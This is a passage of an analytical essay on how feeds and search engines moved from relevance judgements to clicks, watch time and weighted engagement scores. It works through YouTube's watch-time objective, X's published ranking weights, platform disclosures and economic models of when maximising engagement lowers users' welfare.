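The correction's accuracy depends on the propensities. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) estimated weights from real click rates that rose from 1 at the top to only 2.51 at rank 10. With that weight, B's 60 clicks count as about 151 and A stays ahead. Large weights also make the result less stable, because with a weight of 10, one accidental click at rank 10 counts as ten. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason.

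A more serious problem for feeds is that the method corrects for whether people saw a result, not for why they clicked on it. It can cope with mistaken clicks if users are equally likely to click on any irrelevant result they see. A misleading headline breaks this assumption because it attracts more mistaken clicks than an honest one, and the weighting then multiplies those clicks along with the rest.

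### From ratings to behaviour

Recommender systems such as GroupLens and Netflix's began with ratings, which are similar to the grades that TREC judges gave. In one respect ratings were better evidence, because they came from the users whose taste mattered.

Services struggled to collect enough ratings. The Netflix Prize data contained about 100 million, little more than 1 per cent of the roughly 8.5 billion possible pairings of its 500,000 or so customers and 17,000 films. Ratings were also self-selected, because people chose what to watch and then whether to rate it. In 2009 YouTube reported that nearly all its star ratings were five stars, which made them almost useless for telling videos apart. It replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down in 2010, and Netflix did the same in 2017.

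Behavioural data avoids the shortage of ratings because everyone who uses the service leaves a record, including people who never rate anything. Whether that record can stand in for a rating depends on the task. Joachims, Granka and colleagues cite research from 1994 in which the time people spent on a news story indicated how interested they were. But when Kelly and Belkin studied search, reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant, because it varied too much between people and tasks. Even before anyone tried to maximise time spent, it therefore suited feeds better than search engines as a signal.

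*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* explains that YouTube's engineers rarely observe how satisfied a viewer is and have to model noisy behaviour instead.

### YouTube's move to watch time

At first, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to produce as many views as possible, and a click was enough to start a view. Uploaders choose the title and the thumbnail, the small picture that represents the video, and viewers see both before any of the video itself. Uploaders could therefore gain views with misleading titles or thumbnails, and a view still counted if the viewer left after ten seconds. In a blog post about changing this approach, YouTube admitted that it had been rewarding videos for attracting clicks and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

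In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time. It did the same for its search engine later that year, and summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching". Searchers still typed a query, but the ranking now also favoured videos that kept them watching.

Under the new objective, YouTube wanted suggestions that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. The company warned uploaders that shortening a video to raise the percentage of it that people watched would not help, because YouTube valued a video's contribution to a longer session. Padding a video would not necessarily help either, since bored viewers leave. The rule against false promises is still in place, and YouTube's help page *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* describes a high click rate with a low average viewing time as a sign of clickbait.

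Facebook similarly announced in *Showing Better Videos* (2014) that it would rank videos partly by whether people watched them and for how long, in addition to likes, comments and shares.

### Why the odds approximate watch time

Logistic regression normally predicts whether something will happen, such as a click. Covington, Adams and Emre Sargin changed one detail of it to make YouTube's 2016 ranker predict watch time.

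Suppose YouTube shows a video N times and gets k clicks. After click i, the viewer watches for T_i minutes. Ordinary logistic regression gives every showing the same weight. The YouTube engineers instead gave each clicked showing a weight equal to its watch time, and each unclicked showing a weight of 1. If the model outputs a probability p for this video, the loss that training minimises is

loss = −(Σ T_i) ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p)

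The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means that Σ T_i / p equals (N − k) / (1 − p). Rearranging gives the odds:

p / (1 − p) = Σ T_i / (N − k)

The appendix to *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out the remaining step. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives

odds = E(T) / (1 − c)

where E(T) is the average watch time per showing, counting unclicked showings as zero, and c is the click rate k/N. Since 1 / (1 − c) equals 1 + c + c² and so on, a click rate of 0.01 makes the odds about 1 per cent larger than E(T). For ranking videos, that is close enough. The odds are also easy to compute, because the network's raw output z gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the odds are then simply e^z.

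Here is how two videos would compare if YouTube showed each of them 1,000 times:

| Video | Clicks | Average minutes per click | Total minutes | Watch time per showing | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.0150 | 15 / 970 = 0.0155 |
| Accurate title | 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.0600 | 60 / 990 = 0.0606 |

The misleading video ranks first by three to one when videos are ranked by clicks, but the accurate one ranks first by nearly four to one when they are ranked by the odds.

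The approximation is accurate only when clicks are rare. At a click rate of 50 per cent, the odds are double the true watch time, and if every video plays automatically, N − k is zero and the odds are undefined. *CREAD* (2024) raises this objection for short-video apps, where videos play automatically, so those services need other ways to predict watch time.

Watch time is also a distorted measure of interest, even when it is predicted perfectly. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) separates two sources of error. One is video length, since someone equally interested in a two-minute video and a twenty-minute one will usually spend longer on the second. The other is the time people spend on videos that don't interest them, perhaps before they realize it.

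### Did search keep relevance as its goal?

YouTube partly gave up relevance in ranking its search results in 2012. The best evidence about web search comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case whose trial brought out a lot of information about how Google ranks pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results.

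Google relies heavily on user behaviour. The court's 2025 opinion on remedies, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, calls data on user interactions the "raw material" for improving search. This data includes what a person clicks on, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they return from a page. Google's ranking system Navboost trains on 13 months of this data. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the same amount.

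Google still employs human raters, whose grades feed into a measure called information satisfaction, which the company uses to assess the quality of its results. At least one of its newer ranking models also learns directly from both raters' scores and search logs. Clicks have become a large part of the training signal in web search, but judged quality is still used to test the outcome. The behaviour that Google records can also point the opposite way from watch time, because it is usually a good sign when a searcher leaves Google for a page and doesn't come back.

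Google still has to make money from search, which can conflict with serving users well. In emails from early 2019 that became trial exhibits, managers discussed how the search team could help meet revenue targets by increasing the number of queries. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, objected that the team was getting too close to the money. He noted that it would be easy to increase queries in ways that are bad for users, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people have to search again. People who have to search again see more pages, some of them with ads.

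The court also found that, according to a 2020 Google study, the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This shows that Google had little financial reason to fear a decline in quality, but not that it lowered quality on purpose. Google says that its advertising systems do not affect the ranking of ordinary results. The clearest harm the court established was to advertisers. According to passages quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Google raised the price of text ads above the competitive level and gave advertisers less information about the searches behind their ads.

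Google's spending gives a rough idea of its priorities. In 2020 it spent $8.4 billion on running its search engine, excluding payments to partners, and $11.1 billion on its search advertising business. Yet about 80 per cent of queries had no ads, according to an internal document from January 2020 cited in a court filing reproduced in *How Does Google Make Money*. Google earns money when someone is about to buy something, and has much less to gain from keeping a person who wants to know the height of a mountain.

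### Better measurement or advertising income?

Ranking may have moved to clicks and watch time because they were the best available measure of what people want. Early work on learning from clicks supports this explanation. Joachims ran the 2002 experiment at a university, on a search engine that sold nothing, and wanted clicks because relevance judgements were scarce. Netflix also moved from ratings towards viewing behaviour while it was still a subscription service with no advertising. Advertising therefore can't have been necessary for the change, although a subscription company also has a financial reason to keep customers watching.

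The other explanation is that behaviour became the goal because it brought in money. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (Zheng, Chen and Niu, 2025), written by engineers at the streaming service Tubi, argues that ranking by clicks misses the real business objective and that longer watch time leads to more revenue. YouTube gave several reasons in its 2012 post. More viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they found, and it gave uploaders more opportunities to earn revenue. YouTube also noted that households watched several hours of television a day, so it still had a lot of room to grow.

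YouTube's decision to stop ranking videos by views doesn't show whether it wanted to help viewers or increase its income, because either aim would have led to it. A misleading title wastes the viewer's time and leaves YouTube with a viewer who stays for only a few seconds. Fortune (2019) reports that a YouTube spokeswoman described the change as a way to reduce clickbait. There is no reason to doubt this, but the change would also have made sense for a company that cared only about income.

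YouTube rewarded each video for extending the whole viewing session. A two-minute video on fixing a tap would therefore do badly if a satisfied viewer then left to do the repair. If YouTube had wanted only to measure how good each video was, it could have looked at how much of that video people watched and whether they liked it. Further viewing can be a sign of satisfaction, but counting all of it as success fits a plan for growth better than an attempt to measure what people want from a video.

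Google Search also depends on advertising, but it never adopted time on the site as its main objective. Its most valuable searches come from people looking for something to buy, and it can earn money by sending them to other sites. Companies turned to user behaviour because ratings and judgements were scarce, and their business models largely explain which behaviour they chose to maximise.

YouTube no longer treats every minute as equally good. Fortune reported in 2019 that the company was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by OutlierKit, gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. YouTube now surveys some viewers to find out whether the time was worth it.

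## What do large feeds maximise today?

Most large feeds rank posts by predicted user actions. For each post, a model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, a formula engineers call a value model. X, formerly Twitter, has published its weights. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook describe the kinds of signal they use but keep their weights secret.

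### The value model

The score of item i for user u is

score(u, i) = Σ w_k × P(action k | u, i)

The sum runs over every action k the model predicts. The weight w_k is positive for actions the platform wants, such as a reply, and negative for those it doesn't, such as a report. Ranking by the probability of a click is the special case in which only the click has a nonzero weight.

The probabilities in the formula are forecasts, which engineers can check against what users then do. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. A more accurate model would not determine whether a reply should count as much as five likes or fifty.

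Some value models multiply instead of adding. Instagram (2020) gave this formula for its Explore page, which recommends posts from accounts the user doesn't follow:

value = P(like)^w₁ × (1 − P(not interested))^w₂

Suppose w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 3. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 10 per cent chance of "not interested" scores 0.146. A post with a 16 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of "not interested" scores 0.155, so it ranks higher. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the two kinds of formula are closely related.

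The platform then adjusts the scores. Instagram, for example, lowered the scores of further posts by the same author so that one account could not fill the page, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI technology behind Instagram Explore*. The platform applies policy rules afterwards, in the re-ranking stage.

### Scoring two posts with Twitter's 2023 weights

Twitter first released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. These weights are out of date, but they show how the ranking formula works.

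Take a holiday photo that many people would like and a provocative question that fewer people would like but more would answer. The probabilities here are invented:

| Action | 2023 weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Question: probability | Question: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 2% | 0.270 |
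| Total | | | 0.124 | | 0.290 |

The question scores more than twice as much as the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Almost all of the question's points come from a 2 per cent chance of a reply, and the formula gives the same credit for a helpful reply as for an insulting one.

Twitter also predicted negative reactions. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight for a report as about −369. If the user had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting the question, its score would fall by 0.185 points and the photo would return to first place. A post that provokes people therefore ranks well only if they are unlikely to report it.

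Li and Gao criticise ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. In such a sum, any action can make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate. In 2023, 27 percentage points of like probability made up for one percentage point of reply probability. They regard likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as more thoughtful ones. In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sources and 46 per cent with posts that linked to high-credibility ones. They simulated the 2023 system and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts, or even increased it. Holding back posts with few predicted replies and quotes reduced it more.

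The simulation is useful evidence that the form of the equation matters as well as the numbers in it. Its weak point is the assumption that a reply shows thought. A reply takes more effort than a like, but people can type an angry one quickly, and X has since had to deal with posts written to attract replies.

### X's weights in 2026

X released new versions of its code in 2025 and in January and May 2026, but it did not publish the weights of the present system until 13 August 2026. The August release also included the filters and the code X uses to train its ranking model, Phoenix. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, puts the enlarged codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists these weights:

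| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or send as a direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Follow an external link | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

With these weights, the provocative question still scores higher than the photo, but only slightly, at 0.12 to 0.09, because X has cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

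Each weight in X's formula multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will react in a certain way. The formula does not count likes or reports that a post has already received. People quickly divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added a note to the code explaining why this is wrong. On average, a like is also more than a thousand times as likely as a report, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Large weights are large partly because the actions are rare, so the table is a poor guide to what X values most.

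*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk through the August code, reports that X also gives a weight of 0.004 to each second it expects the user to spend on a post. At that weight, 125 seconds add as much as a certain like. Likes are rarely certain, though, and if the chance of one is 5 per cent, a little over six seconds add as much. Both figures assume that the predicted time enters the formula in plain seconds.

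X then adjusts the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later ones keep gradually less, but never below 25 per cent. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. A post with a score of 0.12 would fall to 0.039 if it were the third by its author and the user didn't follow that author. X also spreads out similar posts, and may move one post from a little-known author up to around position 15 or 16 to see how people react to it.

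Some adjustments favour particular relationships. If two users follow each other, X raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for their original posts. The increase applies only to the reply term, so it helps friends the user is likely to answer and does little for those whose posts the user enjoys without replying.

Feeds apply policy rules in addition to the score. X selects 50 posts to show 35 because it expects safety checks to remove some. Those checks are stricter for recommended posts, and 26 of them don't apply to posts from accounts the user follows. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law for the 2026 elections.

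The weights have kept changing. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes to make the feed depend less on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log by one outside reader of the code, reports that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. With the new like weight and the other two weights unchanged, the question outscores the photo by only 0.126 to 0.115.

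Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies do not count when it ranks a post with the reply label. Under that rule the question would drop to 0.026. One switch for the rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was already in force.

### What X withholds

The published weights show how X combines its model's predictions, but X has not released the trained parameters for the version of the model it runs. A post's score changes if the model predicts that a user is twice as likely to reply, and the code alone cannot show why the model predicts that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matters much more than code here because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm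 trained on two different datasets.

The January 2026 version made this problem worse. X replaced the features its engineers had written by hand with a single model, based on the company's language model Grok, that learns from each user's history. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the result less transparent than it first appears. A preference for certain accounts that might once have been visible as a line of code could now be hidden in the model's parameters.

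*What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August release, lists other gaps. X left out the instructions it gives its content-checking system, the way it builds a user's action history, several of the thresholds for how severe a violation must be, and the auction that selects ads.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most systematic check so far, and it covers the 2025 version. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision behind the finished timeline back through some 615,000 lines of code until they reached either an explanation or the end of the public code. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that decide which posts to filter out and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect. The release also contained old, unused code that could easily mislead a casual reader. They have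 not audited the 2026 code in this way, and the August release fills some of the gaps, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the public code is the code X runs.

### What other platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, though an explanation can meet this requirement without giving any numbers. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

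Meta publishes a system card describing each of its feeds. The *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* card describes three steps: the system gathers public posts, uses signals such as how the user has engaged with similar content, and gives a higher rank to posts it predicts will "provide more value for you". The card doesn't give a formula for value. The *Facebook Reels AI system* card, updated in June 2026, adds that the models and their signals change frequently.

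Users can give negative feedback on both services. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a "Not Interested" option, which makes the system try to filter out similar posts, and a "Tune Your Algorithm" feature for choosing topics to see more or less often. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels, its short-video feed, in October 2025. X publishes exactly how much this kind of feedback counts, but Meta doesn't.

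Meta has recently brought back explicit feedback. It asks randomly chosen Reels users, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta trains a model on the answers and uses its predictions in the ranking. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that the older signals had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that just under half of the videos they identified as matches were ones users wanted to see. The survey model's precision was 63.2 per cent.

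This is an improvement in what Meta measures. But the survey question is about interests, and someone can truthfully answer that a video matches theirs and still wish they had gone to bed an hour earlier. Meta has also not disclosed how much weight it gives the survey prediction relative to predicted likes and viewing time.

YouTube's viewer survey comes closer to measuring user welfare than watch time does. The company explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts how everyone else would answer. YouTube also uses clicks, total watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and viewers can mark a video "Not interested" or block a channel from their recommendations. It doesn't publish how much weight the survey gets relative to watch time, so outsiders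 can't judge how far the company has moved from its 2012 objective.

TikTok's help pages list signals it uses to recommend videos, including likes, shares, comments and whether a person watches a video in full or skips it. They say these interactions generally count for more than information about the video or the user's device. TikTok therefore gives a rough order of importance, which Meta does not, but like Meta it gives no numbers.

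### How experiments select the weights

Platforms can't work out the right weight for a reply from first principles, so engineers test different values on users. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of the ranking and compares them with users who keep the old one. Instagram's engineers first tested weights for Explore by replaying past sessions, then used online Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that tries a set of weights on live traffic and uses the result to choose the next set.

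Such a search needs a measure of success, and this measure is a second objective above the value model:

chosen weights = the w that gives the highest T(w)

T is the company's target, which might be time spent or the share of users who return the next day. If T includes time spent, choosing weights by their effect on T will favour those that happen to increase time spent, even if the value model has no term for it.

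Suppose a test of two new versions gives these results:

| Version | Minutes per day | Users who return next week | Say their time was well spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30.0 | 70% | 60% |
| New version A | 28.5 | 69% | 66% |
| New version B | 30.4 | 70% | 61% |

A company that launches a change only if time spent and return visits do not fall will reject a version that users are happier with if it reduces either measure. If the company applies this rule to hundreds of tests a year, the feed will move towards holding people's attention without anyone deciding that it should.

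The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook engineers had trained a model to find posts that users considered "bad for the world" and moved them down the feed. The test reduced the visibility of those posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the posts in place and did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. In this case, Facebook was willing to change the ranking for a purpose other than engagement, but only to the extent that visits did not fall.

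One case doesn't prove that every company applies such a rule to every launch, and companies rarely publish failed tests, but the successes they announce do fit the rule. When Facebook tested a new recommendation model on Reels, it reported a rise in watch time of roughly 8 to 10 per cent, according to Engadget's *Facebook is using AI to supercharge the algorithm that recommends you videos*. Even for the survey model, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports higher engagement and retention along with higher satisfaction. That result doesn't show what Meta would have done with a model that raised satisfaction but lowered engagement. Facebook has at times accepted less time spent, notably when it raised the weight of comments and reshares in 2018, so executives can change the target.

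### How ads enter the ranking

Platforms rank ads in much the same way as posts, except that the advertiser supplies the price. The expected income from showing an ad once is

ad score = bid × P(response | user, ad)

An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance that the user does what the advertiser pays for, such as clicking or buying. If one advertiser bids $2 per click and the user has a 1 per cent chance of clicking, the ad scores 2 cents. A rival ad with a $5 bid but only a 0.3 per cent chance of a click scores 1.5 cents and loses. Meta adds a term for the quality of the ad, so an ad that people tend to hide needs a higher bid to win.

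The bid, like the weight w_k in the value model, sets how much a predicted action counts. The predictions also draw on the same evidence. Meta's *2026* (2026) explains that the company uses what people engage with on Facebook and Instagram to choose which ads to show them. Meta credits this, together with a new model that learns from longer histories of behaviour, with 3.5 per cent more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1 per cent more conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025.

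The platform still has to fit the winning ads among the posts. X does this after ranking the posts. Its code separates posts that are safe for advertisers from those that aren't and places ads only beside the safe ones, which can change the order of the posts. In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that selects organic posts and advertising, as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The August release shows where the ads go but not how X chooses them.

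Ads are also one reason to target time spent, since a feed can show more of them to someone who keeps scrolling. Instagram now lets users edit the list of topics its system infers they like, but Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that users can't ask for fewer ads this way.

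## Why can maximising engagement leave users worse off?

Maximising engagement can leave users worse off because people sometimes watch or click on things they don't value, and a system designed to increase viewing and clicks will recommend those things. "Worse off" here means worse off than with a different ranking. Most of the theory doesn't show that people would be happier without the service. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of several ways this can happen, and the models' assumptions also indicate when the problem should be small.

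### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a site can recommend one of two videos. The next day it asks the user how many minutes of free time each video would have been worth:

| Video | Expected minutes watched | Worth to the user, in minutes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
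| Cooking lesson | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Celebrity feud | 14 | 5 | −9 |

A site that ranks by expected minutes recommends the feud. The user spends 14 minutes on something worth 5, and misses the lesson.

Watch time could still be a decent guide to value across the site, since people usually leave within seconds if they dislike a video. But a ranker picks the few videos with the highest expected watch time out of millions, and some of those are there because they are unusually good at holding attention, regardless of their value. Uploaders then notice what ranks well and make more of it.

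### Two selves in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform that cares only about its users, and not about profit, can still rank content badly if it has to judge their happiness from their behaviour. The paper compares the platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

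In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user sees a stream of items, such as posts or short videos, and two selves share control. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it wants more with probability q, called the span of the content. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items in that session are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, called the content's moreishness, the item appeals to it, and the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

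A session therefore has two parts. While the deliberate self wants more, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. The totals are

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

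The extra items lengthen the session but reduce the user's utility. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, based on how sessions tend to go, and stays away if expected utility is negative.

Here is what happens as content becomes more moreish, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| Moreishness p | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
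| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | | 0 | 0 |

As a platform tested one change after another, a user's sessions would double in length, which would look like a great success until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest social media users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

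The platform could also have doubled session length by improving the content. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions again grow from 5 items to 10, but utility rises to 10 instead of falling to 0. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

Moreishness can benefit users, because gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. Utility then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, and falls after that. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.9, where the user consumes 14.5 items for no net benefit. A platform that started with dull content would therefore help users at first by maximising engagement, but would reduce their utility if it continued past the peak.

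### When engagement is a good proxy

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most engagement differs from the one with the most utility, the more engaging feed must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

The second case can occur even when the user never loses self-control. Suppose a site can explain a repair in two videos worth 4 each or in five worth 1.5 each, with W = 1 and p = 0. The short version gives the user a utility of 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, and the long one 5 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5. A platform that counts videos watched will prefer the long one.

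They also prove that engagement is a good proxy if nothing the platform could show is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value. Let a be the highest moreishness of any feed it could offer, and suppose the average value per item is always within b of some typical value v₀. If L is the session length under the feed that is best for the user, then the utility lost by maximising engagement is at most

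2bL + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and L = 5, the loss is at most 1.1, in a session worth about 5. If a rises to 0.5, the loss could reach 3.1. Engagement should therefore work better on a site where most content is similar in value and easy to put down than on one that mixes lectures with endless short clips.

The model can be extended to the design of the screen. The user chooses from d options, each with a probability p of tempting the impulsive self. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^d. If p is 0.2, this is 20 per cent with one option and 67 per cent with five. More options also give the deliberate self something better to choose, so showing only one isn't necessarily best. But a platform that sets the number of options by testing which number gets the most engagement will often show more than is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also found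 a counterexample in which the platform shows fewer than would be best for the user.

In this model, users who understand their own habits are no worse off on average than if they had never used the platform. Their utility can fall to zero but no further, because at that point they stay away. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay could end up worse off, but the model assumes that users judge the value of a visit correctly. It also assumes that tastes are fixed, whereas a real feed might change what people want.

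### Rare tastes

Users can end up worse off even if they always choose what they like best. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that shows two items at a time to a user, who picks one or neither. The model measures engagement only by whether the user picks something, not by how much they like it.

Popular items are worth about the same to everyone, while niche items are worth a lot to a few people. For example, a popular item might be worth 1 to every user, and a niche item might be worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to everyone else. Choices are also partly random, so people don't always pick the same kind of item.

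If the service shows two popular items, a user picks one of them 84 per cent of the time. Among a hundred users, one loves niche items. If the service replaces one of the popular items with a niche item, the chance of picking something rises to nearly 100 per cent for that user but falls to 76 per cent for the other 99. The replacement lowers total engagement but raises total utility, because the niche fan gains about 97 units of utility while the other 99 users together lose about 45.

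Besbes and colleagues prove that if niche tastes are rare enough, the ranking that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. The service then never learns which users would have loved one.

The alternative policy, PEAR, begins with one popular and one niche item. It keeps showing both kinds as long as the user's choices suggest a taste for niche items, and otherwise switches to popular items only. It never measures utility. When niche fans are very rare and very keen, they almost always pick the niche item, so one refusal is usually enough to rule a user out as a niche fan. Other users pick it by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so their trial lasts about 1.1 rounds on average.

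How much engagement the platform gives up in this trial depends on the weight it gives to future rounds. A platform that counts only the current round would give up 10.6 per cent of engagement and raise utility by 29 per cent. One that values each round at 99 per cent of the one before would give up 0.12 per cent of engagement and raise utility by 53 per cent.

These average gains rely on a few people getting enormous value, while almost everyone else is slightly worse off during the trial. In the model, niche fans also become keener as they become rarer, which keeps the average value of niche items the same. If people's enjoyment of a film were capped, the average gain would shrink as the taste became rarer. In simulations with less extreme distributions, Besbes and colleagues found the same conflict between engagement and utility, but only when strong niche tastes were uncommon.

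An experiment at Netflix counts against the prediction that engagement ranking shows only popular titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group and kept updating it for the other. The updated system learned mainly from engagement signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, yet it moved recommendations away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for plays.

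Moderately popular titles got most of the benefit, while the less popular half of the catalogue gained very little. Better technology therefore seems to solve part of the problem, but it helps least with the rare tastes that Besbes and colleagues worry about most. The six people who wrote the Netflix study all worked for the company.

### When creators respond

Creators also adapt to the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model them as competitors who each decide how much effort to put into quality and how much to put into tricks, such as a sensational headline. In a simple version of the model,

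engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks/t + b

creator's cost = quality + g × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, b is the value of a post that took no effort, and g is less than 1 because tricks take less effort than quality. A creator earns a reward of 1 if the platform shows their post. The user ignores any post with negative utility.

Take t = 1 and b = 1:

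| Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest post | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Rival with a sensational headline | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Honest post after adding tricks | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 |

The rival's post is half as good as the honest one but still beats it, so the honest creator can win only by adding tricks too. If tricks take no effort, every creator adds them until users are barely willing to read the result, and users' utility falls to zero. If the platform instead picks posts at random, creators have no reason to put in any effort. Their posts have no quality and no tricks, so users get the basic value of 1, which is better than the zero they get under engagement ranking.

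Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users have the same tolerance and b is positive, even if tricks cost something. If b is zero or negative, both methods leave users with nothing. With two types of user who differ in tolerance, they found cases where engagement ranking was better than random recommendation and cases where it was worse.

The comparison favours random recommendation more than it may seem to, because the model's random choice is only among posts that the user would be willing to read, whereas a random upload to a real video site could be almost anything. The result also holds only if effortless posts have some value. It is best read as a warning that competition for engagement can use up the value that a good ranking would otherwise create, not as an argument for recommending posts at random.

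Even a platform that only wants engagement can sometimes get more of it by ranking posts by quality than by ranking them by engagement. This can happen when users' tolerance for tricks varies widely, because creators then target particular groups and have little reason to invest in posts that appeal to everyone. But a platform can't observe quality directly.

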